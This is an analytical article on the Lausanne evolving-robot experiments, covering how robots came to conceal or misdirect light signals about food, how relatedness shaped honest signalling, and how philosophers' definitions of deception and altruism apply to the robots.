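The response to blue also varied. The average score was 0.05, but 32.6 per cent of the robots had a negative score, meaning that they retreated from blue more often than they approached it, and 36.1 per cent scored more than twice the average. These groups are less distinct than these figures suggest, because twice the average is only 0.1, or ten more approaches than retreats in a hundred tests. A robot that ignored blue would also score slightly below zero about half the time by chance. If it drove off in a random direction in each test, its score over a hundred tests would typically be about 0.07 from zero. The observed standard deviation was 0.16, so there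 was real variation, but probably well below a third of the robots had evolved to avoid blue.

Theory predicts that a trait should vary more when selection on it is weak, and Mitri and colleagues note that earlier studies of animals had failed to confirm this. The robots' attraction to blue varied more when their use of the lamps had evolved (0.15) than when the lamps flashed at random (0.13) and were a better guide to food. The difference is statistically significant but small.

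Mitri and colleagues suggest that weak selection might also explain why camouflaged moths come in so many patterns. Another explanation, which requires strong selection, is that birds that have learned to spot the most common pattern tend to overlook the rare ones, so each pattern does best while it is rare. The robot experiment included nothing equivalent to this process, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. Mitri said in *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (2009), an article on the science news site Phys.org, that the team did not claim its robots were the same as any animals and aimed to suggest what biologists might test next.

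In a thesis, Mitri proposes a parallel with societies that police cheats. If policing works, cheating becomes rare and there is less to gain from policing, so policing declines and cheating recovers. Mitri cites mathematical models in which mutation keeps both behaviours going in this way.

In the thesis, Mitri also uses the variation to explain why the robots found less food with lamps than without them. The 97.7 per cent of robots with a response to blue between −0.29 and 0.37 performed about equally well. The other 2.3 per cent, which chased blue light or fled from it, scored close to zero, and Mitri attributes the whole loss to them. On these figures, they account for about half of it. If each of them lost 0.28 on a scale that runs to 1, the average would fall by about 0.006, but the 2007 experiment found a loss of about 0.0125, or three quarters of a second per minute.

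Mitri does not say why lamps produced more robots of this kind, but the way the controller works may explain it. A population without lamps never has any blue light, so mutations in the weights that steer a robot by blue light do no harm. When the lamps work, the same mutations can make a robot chase every light in the arena. If so, some of the harm from the lamps was unrelated to hiding food.

### Robots that drove behind the food

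*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a stranger form of hiding. The paper collects stories about computer evolution producing results that its designers did not expect. The organisers asked researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90 and published 32. Mitri and Keller are among the co-authors, who include everyone whose story was chosen.

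According to the entry on the Lausanne robots, the team expected that competing robots would simply keep their lamps off. Some robots instead kept lighting up at the food but drove behind it, so that the food blocked their light from the others. The entry cites only "personal communication" for this. Neither the 2009 article nor Mitri's thesis reports the behaviour, so nobody outside the team can tell how many robots did it, in how many replicates, or whether it spread because it hid the light.

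The story is plausible, though. The food stood a metre from a corner of the arena, and a robot on the corner side would be out of sight from most of the floor. The published measurements do not rule the story out either, because the team counted a robot as lighting up at the food whenever its lamp was on while it touched the paper there, whether or not any other robot could see it. Some of the 11.2 per cent that did so most of the time could have been hidden behind the food. A lamp hidden there would not have raised the information index, which uses what other robots saw. A count of where on the paper the lit robots stood would show whether the story is true.

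The same entry also describes robots that had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and competitors that then evolved to light up at the poison. Lehman and colleagues compare this to aggressive mimicry, in which a predator attracts prey by resembling something harmless. The published data support a weaker claim, that unrelated robots lit up more at the poison than at the food. This would also happen if they had merely stopped lighting up at the food. To show that the robots had evolved to attract others to the poison, Mitri and colleagues would need to find more light there than on the open floor, or more than the 50 per cent that the robots started with, but they report neither.

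### "Robots learn to lie"

The 2009 article attracted wide coverage, most of it about lying. Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* compares the robots to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills an astronaut after being told to conceal its mission. It reports that the robots became much less likely to light up near the food. *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive* (Strickland, 2009) calls them "greedy deception-bots".

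Some of the coverage also got facts wrong. Popular Science (2009) reported that the experimenters had programmed the first generation to light up on finding food. The first robots actually had random weights and flashed anywhere. The mistake implies that honest robots became deceptive, when no generation had ever been honest in that sense. Popular Science also wrote that a third of the robots had evolved to look for the liars by developing an aversion to the light. The figure comes from the 32.6 per cent of robots with a negative response to blue. A robot that retreats from a light cannot tell which robots have misled it, and many of these robots may have been indifferent to blue.

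Popular Science credited the blog of the science writer Ed Yong, whose account was better. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, describes the forced random flashing, explains why the light never became useless, and gives the proportions of robots that stayed dark. Only the headline and a few phrases go beyond the data. For example, the post says that a third of the robots were strongly drawn to blue, but the threshold for that group was a score of 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1.

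In 2007, MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* reported that when outsiders with different genomes joined a clan, its members sometimes flashed far from the food to draw the strangers away. The 2007 research article describes no such test. The robots that lit up away from the food did not belong to clans, and no robot could tell strangers from kin.

The researchers also contributed to the mistaken story about robots that died to save others. Abrams, who told it in Discover, quoted Floreano as saying, "if you eat poison, you die".

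The 2007 article had also called the lights deceptive, but by 2009 Mitri was using different words. The article on information suppression describes robots that conceal information. When Mitri reworked the 2007 article as a thesis chapter, the "deceptive signaling" that Floreano and colleagues had reported became "communication that decreases performance of receivers". In the thesis, Mitri also disputes a well-known 1978 argument by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs that deception should be common in nature because deceivers who outdo honest signallers will leave more offspring. Mitri replies that "deception is not the only outcome to be expected when interests conflict". Great tits sometimes give false alarm calls to scare other birds away from a crowded feeding place, but other animals keep quiet when they find food, and Mitri groups the robots with these quiet animals.

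## How relatedness and chance affect honest signalling

Clones signalled the location of food to one another, while unrelated robots that competed as individuals hid it. Most animals live in groups whose relatedness falls between these extremes, so Mitri and colleagues bred robots at five levels of relatedness to find out whether light becomes a better guide to food gradually as relatedness rises or only among clones.

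### Five levels of relatedness

The signalling experiment used groups of eight robots with the same mixtures of clones as the food-sharing test, giving relatedness values of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1. Each level had 30 replicate populations, for a total of 150, and each population had 100 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Selection acted on individuals throughout, with the best 160 of the 800 robots in each population becoming parents. The food patch was smaller and had room for only six of the eight robots, so crowding still mattered.

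They measured how honest the light was with signal reliability, a version of the 2009 experiment's entropy index that leaves out the moments when a robot sees no blue light. A population whose lamps are mostly dark can therefore score high if the little light it emits is a good guide to the food. For clone groups, Mitri gives 0.16 on the old index and 0.36 on the new one. If the food was equally likely to lie in each of the three dimmer quarters of a robot's view, 0.36 means that it lay in the brightest quarter about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for uninformative light.

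The reliability of signals rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and performance rose with reliability (0.84). Closely related robots lit their lamps more often at the food and less often at the poison and on the open floor. Performance improved up to a relatedness of 0.75 but was no higher among clones, so one outsider in a group of eight did not measurably reduce performance.

Mitri and colleagues attribute the rise in reliability to kin selection, because in groups of relatives a robot that lights its lamp often attracts its own clones. However, reliability rose gradually, whereas Hamilton's rule with a fixed cost and benefit predicts an abrupt switch at one level of relatedness, as in the food-sharing test. The cost of lighting a lamp was probably not fixed, because it depends on how many groupmates follow blue light and whether there is still room at the food, and both changed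 as the robots evolved.

Relatedness accounted for only about a third of the variation in reliability between populations (0.58 squared is 0.34). Even among clones, reliability varied widely, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

### Robots that could not see the lamps

The correlation of 0.84 does not by itself show that honest light helped the robots find food. If a population forages well for some other reason, more of its robots gather at the food, so even randomly flashing lamps mark it better. Good performance would then be the cause of the higher reliability.

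Mitri and colleagues therefore evolved further populations that were blind to blue light. These robots had working lamps, and their use of them could evolve, but the light could not affect any robot's score. Performance no longer rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.12, p = 0.15), so relatedness had made the sighted robots more successful by changing how they used light, not by making them better foragers in general. The number of genomes was also eight times higher in unrelated groups than in clone groups, but if that had mattered much, it would have affected the blind robots too. It remains unclear how much of the 0.84 arose because good foragers crowd around the food.

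Among unrelated robots, light was a less reliable cue to the food in the sighted populations than in the blind ones, and the sighted populations also performed worse. Eleven of the controller's 33 weights feed only the lamp. Selection has no effect on these weights in a blind population, so the light remains an accidental cue to the food. In the sighted populations, selection darkened the lamps at the food, as it had in the 2009 experiment.

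The difference in performance is harder to explain. Mitri and colleagues attribute it to the same loss of information, but blind robots got no information from the lamps, so this loss could bring sighted robots down to the level of blind ones but not below it. To do worse, sighted robots must have responded to blue light in ways that harmed them, either because they followed lights that led away from the food or because mutations made a few of them chase or flee every light. Switching off blue vision in the evolved robots for one set of trials would be a simple test. If their scores rose, the increase would measure the harm done by their response to light.

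### How often a robot signals

Biologists can rarely measure what a receiving animal perceives, so many studies count how often an animal signals and treat the count as a measure of honesty. In the robots, this measure can fail. Two robots might each search for 30 seconds and then feed for 30 seconds, with one lighting its lamp only while feeding and the other only while searching. Both lamps would be on for the same amount of time, but the first would lead followers to the food and the second would lead them away from it.

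Relatedness had no detectable effect on how often the robots signalled overall, but it did affect where they signalled. Mitri and colleagues then compared the 30 replicates within each level of relatedness. In the table, "n.s." marks a correlation that was not statistically significant, and the last two columns come from a variant in which emitting light reduced a robot's fitness.

| Relatedness | Frequency and performance, free light | Reliability and performance, free light | Frequency and performance, costly light | Reliability and performance, costly light |
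|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | n.s. | −0.37 | above 0.41 |
| 0.25 | n.s. | above 0.6 | −0.45 | n.s. |
| 0.54 | n.s. | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
| 0.75 | n.s. | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
| 1 | +0.88 | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |

When robots were not penalised for emitting light, populations that signalled more did worse if the robots were unrelated and better if they were clones. Unrelated robots mostly lit up away from the food, so more light probably misled them more. Among clones, the correlation may reflect the two conventions of the 2007 experiment. Robots that signalled food scored higher than robots that signalled poison, and probably kept their lamps on for longer.

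The correlations at intermediate relatedness are unstable. In Mitri's thesis, which reports the experiment with 20 replicates per level instead of 30, the correlation at a relatedness of 0.54 was −0.53 and significant. It was not significant with 30 replicates.

Mitri and colleagues give two animal examples of the same ambiguity. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely in a nest of siblings than in a mixed nest, and ground squirrels give more alarm calls when they live among relatives. Biologists count both the weaker begging and the more frequent calling as honest signalling. Loud begging takes food from nestmates, whereas alarm calls mainly help others. Mitri and colleagues recommend measuring signals where they are received, which is easy with a robot's camera and much harder with an animal's eyes.

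### Putting a price on light

Frequency might have been a poor guide only because robots could use their lamps without penalty, so Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment, taking 0.04 points from a robot's total for each time step its lamp was on. A robot that kept its lamp on for the whole minute lost as many points as it would have by feeding for 2.4 seconds less.

Relatedness, reliability and performance were linked much as before, but more closely related robots now signalled more often (a correlation of 0.48). Among robots with a relatedness of 0.54 or more, populations that signalled more also performed better. A likely reason is that selection now favoured turning lamps off where they did no good, so the remaining signals more often helped clones.

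The evidence against counting signals is therefore weaker than the article's conclusion suggests. With free light, reliability predicted performance significantly better than frequency only at relatedness 0.54 and 0.75. With costly light, it did so only among unrelated robots. Mitri and colleagues also write that reliability correlated positively with performance whether or not light had a cost, but with costly light at a relatedness of 0.25 the correlation was −0.35, just short of significance (p = 0.053). The finding that the meaning of frequent signalling depends on relatedness does hold up. In both versions of the experiment, more signalling went with worse performance among unrelated robots and better performance among clones.

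Making light costly to produce did not make unrelated robots signal honestly. Biologists have argued since the 1970s that costs can keep signals honest, an idea known as the handicap principle, but this requires the signal to cost less for individuals that have the quality it advertises. Producing light cost the robots the same amount near food as elsewhere.

### The same prediction in bacteria

In their 2012 review of the field, *Using Robots to Understand Social Behavior*, Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues conceded that hardly any hypotheses from robot studies had been tested in living organisms. One such hypothesis, from Mitri's thesis, was that signals become more reliable as relatedness increases.

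Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, tested a similar prediction from signalling theory in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its cells release signal molecules and respond to them by making more signal, along with enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. Nearby cells share the digested food, so a cell can save energy by signalling less or ignoring the signal. The researchers started each tube of bacteria from one, two or ten colonies, with more colonies giving lower relatedness, then mixed the tubes and picked new colonies from the mixture. After 20 rounds, or about 120 bacterial generations, signalling had partly broken down in the lines with low relatedness, where mutants that signalled less and responded less had spread.

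The parallel with the robots is close but not exact. Unrelated robots also evolved to emit less light at the food and to respond less to it, but Popat and colleagues measured how active the signalling gene was and how much enzyme the cells made, which is closer to the frequency of signalling than to its reliability. They also found no evidence for the theoretical prediction that at intermediate relatedness some cells would signal too much and so coerce their neighbours into extra work. Lines under the same regime lost their signalling through different mutations.

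### Two systems from one set of rules

Chance also affected which signals evolved, even when the robots had no reason to mislead one another. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) evolved 20 populations for 1,000 generations under identical conditions. Every group consisted of 20 clones. The arena held no poison and one patch of food, which gave off no light, so a robot could detect it only by driving onto it. Each robot could light up in green or blue and see both colours.

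All 20 populations evolved to light up in one colour, either green or blue, at the food, and on average they did so 86 per cent of the time. Wischmann and colleagues call this the primary colour. In 11 populations it was the only signal. In the other nine, the robots also lit up in the second colour while they were away from the food. This use of the second colour accounted for nearly all the difference in signalling between populations.

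A look at the controller suggests how small the initial difference may have been. Its floor sensor feeds the highest possible value into the network on the food and the lowest possible value elsewhere, which on the network's scale are +1 and −1. One weight connects this sensor to the green output and another connects it to the blue output. A colour can light up only if its output is above zero, and if both are, the stronger one wins. Leaving out the camera inputs, the signs of the two weights determine the signals:

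| Weight to green | Weight to blue | On the food | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Green or blue, whichever weight is larger | Dark |
| + | − | Green | Blue |
| − | + | Blue | Green |
| − | − | Dark | Green or blue |

The first row is a one-signal system and the two middle rows are two-signal systems. Each row should turn up in about a quarter of random genomes, so every population probably started with robots of all four types. Which type spread first would have depended on which robots also happened to steer usefully in response to the light.

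Populations that evolved one signal and those that evolved two diverged within ten generations. In the one-signal populations, lighting up at the food spread faster than lighting up on the open floor, and the second colour had almost disappeared by generation 50. In the two-signal populations, the second colour spread across the open floor first and remained at least as common as the signal at the food.

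Wischmann and colleagues tested when each signal began to matter by blocking one colour at a time, either at the food or elsewhere, in all 1,000 generations of every population. In the one-signal populations, blocking the primary colour at the food reduced performance from generation 20 onwards, and blocking the second colour never made a significant difference. In the two-signal populations, blocking the second colour on the open floor reduced performance in every generation after the first.

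This early dependence may explain why the nine populations kept their second signal. In the simplified table, a single mutation that changes one sign can turn off the lamps on the open floor. But the robots already steered by the second colour, so a group that stopped emitting it would have found less food. Wischmann and colleagues describe the two systems as fitness peaks separated by a valley, as in the 2007 experiment.

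The researchers attribute the split to the order in which mutation and recombination produced useful traits. But each population also began with its own 100 random genomes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that order from the effect of the starting genomes. Rerunning evolution several times from one saved first generation would show how much the starting genomes determined the outcome.

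### Better alone, worse in company

Robots with one signal spent 19.6 per cent of their time on the food, compared with 16.8 per cent for robots with two. Wischmann and colleagues reported a relative advantage of 15.3 per cent, although calculating it from the rounded averages gives nearly 17 per cent.

They then made the populations compete. Each contest put ten clones from one population in the arena with ten clones from another, and at most 14 robots could fit around the food. Every population faced all 19 others, for a total of 38,000 group pairings per population.

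| | 11 one-signal populations | 9 two-signal populations |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the food among their own kind | 19.6% | 16.8% |
| Time on the food in competition | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| Loss | 43.6% | 16.1% |

The two-signal populations were therefore less efficient but more robust. No population had met strangers during its evolution, so this robustness was a by-product of selection for something else.

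Wischmann and colleagues do not establish why one-signal robots lost so much. One possibility is that populations used the same colour for different things. If green marked the food in one population and empty floor in another, a robot that followed green would drive towards rivals that had found nothing. Robots with two signals would still have a second colour to go by. Another possibility is that the one-signal robots had half as many groupmates to signal to them, which would have hurt them even without rivals. A control with ten clones alone in the arena would separate the two effects. The averages also cover contests between populations of the same kind, so they don't show how often two-signal robots beat one-signal robots head to head.

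### Why the selection rule is not enough

Wischmann's populations shared everything that the experimenters controlled: the arena, the controller, the score, the way of choosing parents and the relatedness of groupmates. One could have predicted from these conditions that the robots would evolve to signal food, as all 20 populations did, but not whether a particular population would use one signal or two. Eleven of the 20 used the more common strategy, which is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The final scores would not have identified the populations that coped best with strangers either, because the ranking by score was the reverse of the ranking in competition.

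The outcome of selection is sometimes more predictable. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) evolved 40 populations of paired agents on a circular track with a nest and five feeding sites. In each trial, only one site held food, and only one agent, the sender, could detect it. The sender could signal to the receiver while both were in the nest, and the pair's score depended on how long the receiver then spent at the food site.

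The experimenters gave the sender a signal of adjustable strength and expected the sender to indicate the site by varying it. Communication evolved over 25,000 generations, but the receivers did not use the signal's strength. In 38 populations they relied on when the signal began, and in 21 on how long it lasted. Both had started as cues, because a sender returning from a nearby site reached the nest sooner and stayed there longer.

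When the experimenters forced senders to move at a constant speed in one direction, timing no longer conveyed any information. All 40 populations then evolved to use signal strength, and they scored higher (0.510) than the populations that had relied on timing (0.472). But they took on average 42 times as many generations to beat the best score possible without communication. When timing was available, populations settled on the worse system long before the better one could appear.

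Both of Wischmann's systems could evolve in the first few generations, and the populations split almost evenly between them. In the 2023 experiment, timing evolved so much faster than signal strength that chance hardly affected which one prevailed. Predicting which system will evolve requires knowing how soon mutation is likely to produce each one, which cannot be worked out from the rule for choosing parents.

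## Whether the robots are altruists and deceivers

Newspapers called the robots liars, and the Lausanne researchers called some of them altruists. Both words can fit if they describe effects on survival and reproduction, but not if they describe motives. Biologists and philosophers disagree about which effects count, so each of the robots' behaviours has to be judged separately.

The robots do not lie in the traditional sense of the word. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lit lamp is not a statement, and a controller with 33 weights holds no beliefs. A robot could not be lied to either, since a liar must believe the listener is a person. Deception is harder to rule out because it does not require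 a statement. People can deceive by packing a bag as if for a holiday or by wearing a police uniform.

### Deceiving on purpose

Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The robots don't meet this definition, because the controller cannot hold an aim concerning another robot, and the robot that drives towards a misleading light has no belief that could be false. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that deception can be unintentional, but even on their account the victim must be capable of belief.

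Chisholm and Feehan also broke with tradition by counting some concealment as deception. In their example, someone hides a section of the newspaper so that another person will not learn of a distant earthquake. They call this "negative deception", because it prevents a true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the usual reply, that ignorance is not error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. On this view, the person who hid the newspaper did not deceive the reader by keeping them ignorant. Biologists have a similar disagreement about animals that keep quiet about food they find, and it affects how to describe robots that switch off their lamps when they find food.

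### Deceiving by effect

Female *Photuris* fireflies, which biologists treat as a standard case of deception, probably have no intentions either. They copy the mating flashes of the genus *Photinus* and eat the males that respond. To include such cases, biologists require a benefit to the signaller instead of an intention to deceive. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) set three conditions: a receiver registers something from a signaller; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant, for example, that a predator was near; and no predator is near.

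Deceit differs from error in that the signaller benefits. A bird that gives an alarm call because it mistook a leaf for a hawk has made an error, but one that calls without having seen anything and then takes the food the others abandon has deceived them. Searcy and Nowicki consider mental states largely irrelevant here, because a false alarm has the same harms and benefits whether or not the caller can form an intention.

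In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to define deception without the signal's meaning as well. He says a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deception if senders do this systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but show that Skyrms's measure is faulty. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups. If a player lifts one cup and finds it empty, the chance that the ball is under each of the others rises from a third to a half. The player has learned something, but the measure classes this as misinformation because the probability of a wrong cup has risen. The same problem could arise with the robots. If clones lit up on both the food and the poison and nowhere else, each light would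 help its receivers by ruling out the open floor, but a light at the food would also raise the probability of poison. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, likewise finds that Skyrms's theory classes some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender benefits in a way that makes the signal no accident, for example because the benefit makes the signal more common over time. They drop the requirement that the receiver loses, because the loss doesn't help explain why anyone sends the signal.

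Two other accounts are based on a behaviour's history. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, call a trait deceptive if its function is to misinform others or keep information from them, and it succeeds. A trait's function is the effect that explains why it spread. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them.

In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) holds that deception requires exploitation. The signal must trigger a response that the receiver has because it is beneficial in some other situation, and the signal must make that situation seem more likely. Selection must also have maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of this response. Neither Birch nor Artiga and Paternotte require the sender to gain or the receiver to lose.

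### Five behaviours

Without any light, the food has a 25 per cent chance of being in each quarter of a searching robot's view. In the earlier example with an information index of 0.12, the level reached at generation 16, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent. So whenever the brightest quarter is the wrong one, the light has lowered the probability of the correct quarter from 25 to roughly 16 per cent.

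This figure is the same whether the robots at the food have turned off their lights, a robot in the open has turned its light on, or a random flash has come at a bad moment, so the accounts have to distinguish these cases in some other way. The probabilities come from counting over many trials, and no robot calculates them. Skyrms, and Fallis and Lewis, define them without reference to a mind, since even bacteria send signals.

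Random light, which happened to mark the food, is the easiest case. Searcy and Nowicki reserve the word "signal" for traits that selection shaped or maintains because they convey information. In the experiment with disconnected lamps, no genome influenced the flashes, so they could not spread however beneficial they were. They therefore had no function and belonged to no strategy, even though some came from the open floor and drew searchers away, which benefited the robots already feeding.

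Definitions of deception differ on whether going dark at the food counts. Under Artiga and Paternotte's it does, because darkness spread by keeping rivals from finding the food. Searcy and Nowicki are reluctant to include withheld signals. They imagine an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays silent over a small find. Its calls are reliable, and it breaks no convention by keeping the small finds to itself. The biologist Marc Hauser counts silence as deceptive if the animal typically signals in that situation and gains by not doing so. His rule hardly covers the robots, because they never had a habit of signalling at the food, and their lamps started out lit about half the time wherever they were.

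For Fallis and Lewis, whether the dark robots withhold information or falsify it depends on where the searcher ends up. If it sees no light at all, it still has a 25 per cent chance in every direction, so the robots have only withheld information. If their darkness leaves a stray lamp as the brightest light, they have falsified information, because the searcher is further from the truth than it would be without any light. The falling information index shows only that light became a poor guide, so most of the 2009 evidence concerns withholding.

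Lighting up away from the food while others still approach blue comes closest to the ordinary idea of deception. The early robots evolved to approach blue because much of the light came from the food. This fits Birch's requirement that the response was beneficial in a different situation. A robot that lights up in the open exploits this response by drawing others away, which leaves it more room at the food.

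It is unclear whether selection favoured the light in the open, as the accounts of Birch and of Artiga and Paternotte require. The robots used their lamps less and less over the generations, with the steepest drop at the food, so the remaining light in the open may be left over from the random flashing. The 4.7 per cent loss in performance does not settle this, because leftover light would mislead rivals too. Comparing the sighted and blind populations of the relatedness experiment would help. If sighted robots lit up more often in the open than blind ones, selection must have favoured the light itself.

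Some philosophers prefer to define deception in terms of mimicry. In *Deception as mimicry* (2023), a mimic is an organism that changes to resemble a model, as harmless snakes do when they evolve the coloured rings of venomous ones. This definition fits the robots awkwardly because all their lamps looked alike from the first generation. No resemblance had to evolve, and selection could change only where the robots used their lamps.

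The effect of lighting up at the poison depends on how other robots respond to blue light. In some clone populations, robots lit up at the poison and avoided blue, so the light was an honest warning. A robot that approaches blue would instead drive to the poison and lose points. All the effect-based accounts would count this as deception if selection had favoured it, but the published figures do not establish that it did.

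If the anecdote is true, parking behind the food with the lamp on resembles hiding the newspaper. It looks more cunning than switching off the lamp to someone watching from above, but the effect is the same for a searcher whose view the food blocks. Artiga and Paternotte's definition counts it as deception because it requires no signal. Searcy and Nowicki's definition and Birch's exclude it because no signal reaches the rival. For Fallis and Lewis, parking there, like going dark, would mislead only if it left a stray lamp as the brightest light.

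| Behaviour | Intentional account | Searcy and Nowicki | Fallis and Lewis | Birch | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random light that marks food | No | No | No | No | No |
| Going dark at the food | No | No | Only if it steers others wrong | No | Yes |
| Lighting up away from food, others approach blue | No | Yes | Yes, while light still predicts food | Yes, if selection favoured the light | Yes, if selection favoured the light |
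| Lighting up at poison, others approach blue | No | Yes, if the sender gains | Yes, if the sender gains and light still predicts food | Yes, if selection favoured the light | Yes, if selection favoured the light |
| Parking behind the food | No | No | Only if it steers others wrong | No | Yes |

### Deception that wears off

A light in the wrong place can mislead only while other lights indicate the true direction. If the information index fell to zero, a light in the wrong quarter would leave the probability of the true direction at 25 per cent. The robot would behave exactly as its ancestors did, but it would no longer mislead anyone in Fallis and Lewis's sense.

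They describe a similar process among imaginary animals. Females are of three equally common types, terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and have two signals. At first only terrestrial females use signal A. Amphibious females score 5 points instead of 2 when males take them for terrestrial ones, so some begin to use signal A as well. When two sevenths of them do, a male who receives signal A from an amphibious female is misled, because the signal lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. The signal keeps spreading until all amphibious females use it. It then means "terrestrial or amphibious" and gives each of those types a probability of 1/2, so it no longer misleads anyone.

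By this reasoning, *Photuris* no longer deceives the male firefly once its mimicry is established, because a flash then means that either a mate or a predator is nearby, which is true. Fallis and Lewis accepted this conclusion. Birch objects that it excludes one of biology's core examples of deception. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis offer a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the male.

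For the robots, deception in the narrower sense is therefore most plausible in the generations after light had become a cue to the food and before it became mostly uninformative. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable on average, meaning that receivers gain by responding to them. The slight attraction to blue that remained after 500 generations would fit this if the light still helped a little. The loss of 4.7 per cent does not contradict it, since that figure compares populations with and without working lamps, not a robot that follows the light with a groupmate that ignores it.

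*After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, argues that if functional deception can evolve in systems as simple as the Lausanne robots, its presence alone is poor evidence that an animal has a sophisticated mind. It recommends comparing species by how complex their deception is, or by how many contexts they use it in.

### Is helping a clone altruism?

Birch makes the same distinction between effect and motive for altruism. Psychological altruism is helping out of concern for others, as when Captain Oates walked out of the tent to improve his companions' chances. A diseased ant that leaves its colony to die alone also protects others, but nobody supposes it acts out of concern. Its behavior is biologically altruistic because it reduces the ant's own survival or reproduction, helps other ants, and persists by natural selection because of that help. The robots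 had no concern for anyone, so only the biological sense could apply to them.

Even in that sense, one can object to calling a robot an altruist when it helps its clones. A robot that shares food with seven copies of itself passes on more of its genome than one that keeps the food. Few people would call a skin cell an altruist, though it also works and dies for the good of genetically identical cells.

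The objection would rule out all biological altruism. Under Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads when a genome gains more through relatives than it loses through the altruist. If that gain cancelled the loss, no act that satisfied the rule would be altruistic. Biologists therefore count only the actor's own offspring when they decide whether an act is altruistic, and use the benefit to relatives to explain how the act evolved. Fallis and Lewis include benefits to the sender's genes when they define deception, so under their definition a robot could gain from the same act that makes it an altruist.

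In the food-sharing experiment, sharing lowers a robot's own score and therefore its chance of reproducing. Suppose eight robots deliver one item each, a kept item is worth 0.25 points to its owner, and a shared one is worth 1 point in total to the others. If all eight share, each scores 1. A robot that kept its item while the other seven shared would score 1.25.

In a group of eight clones, though, no such robot can arise, because all eight have the same genome. If one kept its food as a rule, so would the rest, and each would score 0.25. A robot that shares therefore makes a sacrifice only by comparison with a situation that evolution never tested. Groups with seven clones and one outsider provide a better example of altruism. When the outsider shares, its points go to seven unrelated robots, and its genome gets nothing back within that group.

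Whether a token-pushing robot is an altruist depends on the rule for choosing parents, even if it drives in exactly the same way. Winfield writes that related robots pushed the large tokens at the expense of their own individual fitness. That description is fair under individual-level selection, at least for the robot that waits at a large token while others collect small ones. Under group-level selection, however, a large token adds ten points to the group's total and a small token adds one, so a robot that helps bring in a large token acts in its own interest by raising its chance of becoming a parent.

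Deception also need not be selfish. Birch gives the example of the southern pied babbler, a bird that breeds in family groups. Adults give a purr call when they bring food, and nestlings learn to beg when they hear it. After an alarm call, adults give the same purr without any food, and the fledglings move towards them and away from the predator. This is deception under Birch's definition, because the fledglings respond to a call that has meant food, but it benefits them. It may also be altruistic if calling near a predator endangers an adult that is not their parent. Researchers have found nothing comparable among the robots, since the misleading light came from unrelated robots that had something to gain.

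### The case for evolving moral machines

Some writers on machine ethics hope that moral behaviour could develop in machines without anyone programming it. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), distinguish two ways of building a machine that behaves ethically. In the top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory, such as a set of duties or the greatest happiness principle, and turn it into rules. In the bottom-up approach, they impose no theory and create an environment that selects or rewards appropriate behaviour. Wallach and Allen expect machines to need a mixture of both. Taken alone, the bottom-up case rests on four premises:

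1. Human moral behaviour arose through evolution and learning, before anyone had stated a theory of it.
2. Nobody can state an ethical theory precisely enough for a machine to follow it in every situation.
3. Selection among machines can produce behaviour of the same kind, such as helping others at one's own expense.
4. The behaviour will last when the machines leave the conditions in which it evolved.

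The Lausanne results seem to support the claim that selection can produce such behaviour. Floreano and Keller include cooperation "and even altruism" among the complex traits that a few hundred generations of selection produced in robots whose simple neural networks contained no moral rules.

But the make-up of the groups determined whether robots helped. Unrelated robots stopped sharing food at every cost the experimenters tried. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast in pairs of simulated robots that could not remember past encounters. Robots paired with their clones evolved to help at a high rate in ten simulations of 500 generations. Robots with random partners became efficient foragers, but they helped less often than they would have by chance if the partner had been invisible. This means they actively avoided helping,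 perhaps partly because collisions are harmful.

This is also a reason to doubt that the behaviour would last. A clone-bred robot moved into a group of seven keepers would go on giving its food away, because its genome is fixed. In the example above, it would score 0 while each of the others scored 0.39. If selection continued in the new groups, sharers would soon disappear. Something similar happened to the token pushers when the experimenters changed how they awarded points, and within 200 generations they favoured small tokens over large ones.

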